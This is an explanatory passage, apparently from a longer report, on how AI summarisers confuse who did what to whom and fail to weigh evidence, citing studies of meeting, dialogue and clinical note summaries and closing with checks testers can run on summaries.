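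These answers come from mid-2025 models, including GPT-4o, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. Among the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get facts right and still fail on context and judgement. This suggests the problems lie more in the later steps than in identifying who did what to whom.

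Research on errors in generated text often has the same gap. *InFi-Check* (2026) has separate categories for wrong predicates, entities, circumstances, references and links between statements. A summary that reversed Lee and Okafor and one that gave the wrong title for a play would probably both count as entity errors, so a high rate of entity errors wouldn't show that models reverse roles.

### Who said it, and who has to do it

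Studies of dialogue summaries come closer to measuring whether models track who did what, because some count swapped speakers. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked 192 summaries that Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. One error category is crediting the wrong speaker, for example writing that the assistant found a recipe "yummy" when the human had said so. The annotators found at least one error in who spoke or in the order of the turns in 24% of the summaries, so at most 24% had swapped speakers.

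This category concerns who made a remark, which is only part of the problem. If Okafor tells a meeting "I was warned by Lee", a summary could correctly attribute the remark to her but say that she warned Lee.

Two of the study's other categories are relevant to intentions. In 20.8% of the summaries, the model presented something a speaker had said as an established fact. In a workplace dispute, that would turn "Okafor said that Lee had warned her" into "Lee had warned her", which keeps the roles correct but favors Okafor's account. In the other category, the model added its own explanations, such as a guess that someone wanted a steak recipe because they were hungry. These mostly came at the end of the summary. In a summary of a complaint, the model could invent a motive this way.

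In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) looked for similar errors in meeting assistants. They built a program that generates questions a participant might ask about a meeting and learns which kinds cause mistakes. More than 60% of the failures were overconfident paraphrases, unjustified quantities or remarks credited to the wrong speaker. The program found failures in 5.2% of answers from GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% from GPT-4.1 and 15.3% from GPT-4.1-mini. These rates overstate how often ordinary questions go wrong, because the search concentrates on hard ones. In a direct comparison, the program's questions produced failures 7.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% for random questions.

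Meeting assistants also list what each person has to do after the meeting. If Priya agrees to send Tom the figures, the assistant must recognise Priya as the sender and Tom as the recipient. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial meetings with known right answers.

| System | Audio only | Audio and outputs from earlier meetings | Emails, slides and voice samples added |
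|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | 48.5% | 50.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemini models | 6.9% | 7.1% | 63.0% |

*How often each system named the right person for a task, from Porada and colleagues.*

The score of 6.9% may reflect failures to identify speakers. Reversed roles can't plausibly explain it. A system given only audio may correctly detect that the speaker has promised to send the figures but be unable to name the speaker. The large gain from the added material, which included samples of each participant's voice, supports this explanation. Even with that material, the systems often failed to identify the same speaker consistently across meetings, so the remaining errors still include mistakes about both identity and role. To measure role errors alone, a tester would have to give the systems a correct transcript with every speaker named.

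*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that a language model can correct some wrong speaker labels while it summarises. This is presumably because what was said often suggests who said it, much as "chopped", "chef" and "onion" suggest who did the chopping. The same guesswork could also lead the model to replace a label that was right but surprising, for example when a trainee reprimands a manager.

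In medicine, attributing information to the wrong person can put a false history on someone's record. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* had to correct drafts that included symptoms described by someone other than the patient. One kind of error attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. The interviews show that such errors happen, but not how often. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of these note-taking systems, warns that a note can keep the right words but assign them to the wrong source, and may read so naturally that nobody notices. In social work, where notes may record who harmed whom, Parker (2026) warns in *Scribe and prejudice?* of serious consequences if staff don't review the output properly.

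### Was "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" a role error?

BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* reports that in December 2024, Apple's iPhone software combined several BBC notifications into one summary that included the false claim "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione was under arrest, accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson.

The software kept the alleged gunman as the agent and also put him in the victim's place. This is an error about a participant, but not the reversal that a misread passive would produce, which would have read "Brian Thompson shoots Luigi Mangione". The model may have lost track of the victim while shortening the text, combined words from separate notifications or invented the event. The BBC's article doesn't quote the original notifications, so we can't tell from it which of these happened.

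The article also mentions a notification that read "Netanyahu arrested", based on a *New York Times* report that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Netanyahu is the patient of the arrest in both versions, so the roles are right, but the summary turned a warrant for his arrest into an arrest.

Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, understood that the summaries came from a 3-billion-parameter model running on the phone. Summaries from such a small 2024 model are weak evidence about the large models companies now use to summarise documents, though small models are still common on phones.

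### Knowing a fact without giving it weight

A model might assign every role correctly, list the facts that bear on a motive and then judge the motive without using them. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) tests identifying evidence separately from using it. The researchers invented 500 situations in which sources disagree about something, such as where an object is. In the main comparison, one source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked a model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which of the two sources' accounts it supported. Then they swapped the records and asked again.

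If account B comes from the second source, the measure of influence is

effect = share choosing B when the second source has the better record − share choosing B when the first source does

If a model chose B in 90% of cases with the records in one arrangement and in 20% with them swapped, the effect would be 70 percentage points. The effect would be zero if the records had no influence on its choices.

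| Model | Named the source with the better record | Effect of exchanging the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

*Six of the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested.*

All six models could name the more reliable source almost every time, but how often this affected their choice ranged from never to always. If the two accounts were otherwise equally good, it would make sense to side with the more reliable source every time, which would give an effect of 100 points. But Zhang and colleagues don't score these choices as right or wrong, because the evidence leaves the dispute open. When they added a trusted record that settled the dispute, nearly all the stronger models gave the right answer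 at least 96% of the time.

The order of the text could also affect a summary more than the evidence does. Changing only where the reports appeared moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, but GPT-6 Sol's by 0.2. If a model with this bias summarises a dispute, its summary may depend on whose statement comes first in the file.

Restating the facts just before the decision raised the effect of the sources' records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source did not reliably change this effect further, but adding a rule for weighing them raised it to about 65 points in both 27B models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout, although the rule made that model more sensitive to whether two reports came from separate evidence. The researchers tried these changes only on Qwen models, so other families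 may react differently.

The experiment is about reliability, so it doesn't show that models disregard roles when they judge motives, but it does show that a model can list facts correctly without using them. In the ROLECUE test with images, some models likewise identified both agents but misjudged whether they matched. A model could therefore correctly state that Lee had warned Okafor twice before the report and still give the same opinion of her motive as if he had never warned her.

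### Checks to run before relying on a summary

The experiments suggest several checks that need no access to a model's internals. These checks work best on reversible clauses, since a model can get most others right by guessing. The tester should also run them with the full document and the usual instructions, because some models misread more sentences when given other tasks at the same time.

A tester can check a summary by asking the model who did what to whom. The model lists each important action with its agent, its patient and the sentence that supports them, and the tester compares this list with the summary. An open question avoids the bias towards "yes" that affected some models in ROLECUE. The question shouldn't name either participant, because the model could then find the other by elimination. This check will miss an error that the model makes in both the list and the summary,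 so a person still has to read the supporting sentences.

Having a second model review summaries helps only partly. When Ramnath and colleagues asked models to find swapped speakers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 73%, GPT-5 71% and a smaller Qwen model 59%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty summaries the reviewer catches and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing gives 50%. A reviewer at 73% might catch 60% of the faulty summaries and pass 86% of the sound ones. Newer models may do better, but a tester should measure this before relying on them.

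A tester can exchange Lee and Okafor throughout the source file, along with their titles and pronouns, and check whether they also change places in the summary. If they don't, the model is probably guessing from what usually happens. This check doesn't detect a model that assumes the first noun is the agent, because that model would swap them too.

| Sentence | Who gave the warning? | First-noun heuristic | Plausibility heuristic |
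|---|---|---|---|
| The manager was warned by the trainee | trainee | manager (wrong) | manager (wrong) |
| Participants swapped: The trainee was warned by the manager | manager | trainee (wrong) | manager |
| Active version: The trainee warned the manager | trainee | trainee | manager (wrong) |

*Why a tester needs both a swap and a change of voice.*

A model passes the test if its answer changes when the participants swap places. A model that relies on the plausibility heuristic fails because it gives the same answer both times. One that relies on the first-noun heuristic passes, even though both of its answers are wrong.

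A tester can compare a model's summaries of active and passive versions of the same sentence. Rewriting "Mr Lee was reported by Ms Okafor" as "Ms Okafor reported Mr Lee" shouldn't change who did what in the summary. This check catches the first-noun heuristic, which gives a different agent for each version. It misses the plausibility heuristic, which gives the same agent for both, so the tester needs the swap as well. Neither check covers patients that look like agents in sentences without an ordinary passive, such as "The chef hired last month worked overtime", where the chef is the one being hired. The tester also has to ignore harmless differences in emphasis and repeat each version a few times, because a model's wording can vary between runs.

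**Tests should use the source language.** If a translation program turns "Den Kunden warnt der Arzt" ("The doctor warns the client") into "The client warns the doctor", an English summary can be faithful to the translation and still name the wrong person as giving the warning. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* measured a similar effect in simulated medical visits. Of 20 interpreting errors, two AI note-taking systems carried 11 and 12 into the medical record. Of the 10 errors that concerned what the patient had said, they carried over 8 and 10.

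Testing with the original text shows whether the whole process works, but it requires a reviewer who reads the original language well. If the service translates internally before it summarises, the test also won't show which stage caused an error. A good result in Turkish doesn't establish that the same model can handle German, since ROLECUE scores were uneven across languages.

**A tester can also change a fact that bears on the motive.** The checks above concern roles, and a model could pass all of them while misjudging intentions. In a test adapted from Zhang and colleagues, the tester keeps the roles fixed and either moves the two warnings to after the report or removes them. If the original summary suggests that Okafor retaliated against Lee, that suggestion should disappear from the summaries of both altered versions. If it stays, the model isn't basing it on the warnings. Its disappearance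 would show that the model responded to the evidence, but the original suggestion may still have been wrong, because the file may not have contained enough to show why Okafor reported Lee.

All of these checks are more reliable with more passages. If a tester finds no role errors in 100 independent passages, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An organisation that summarises 10,000 similar passages a year could then have up to 300 summaries that put someone in the wrong role.
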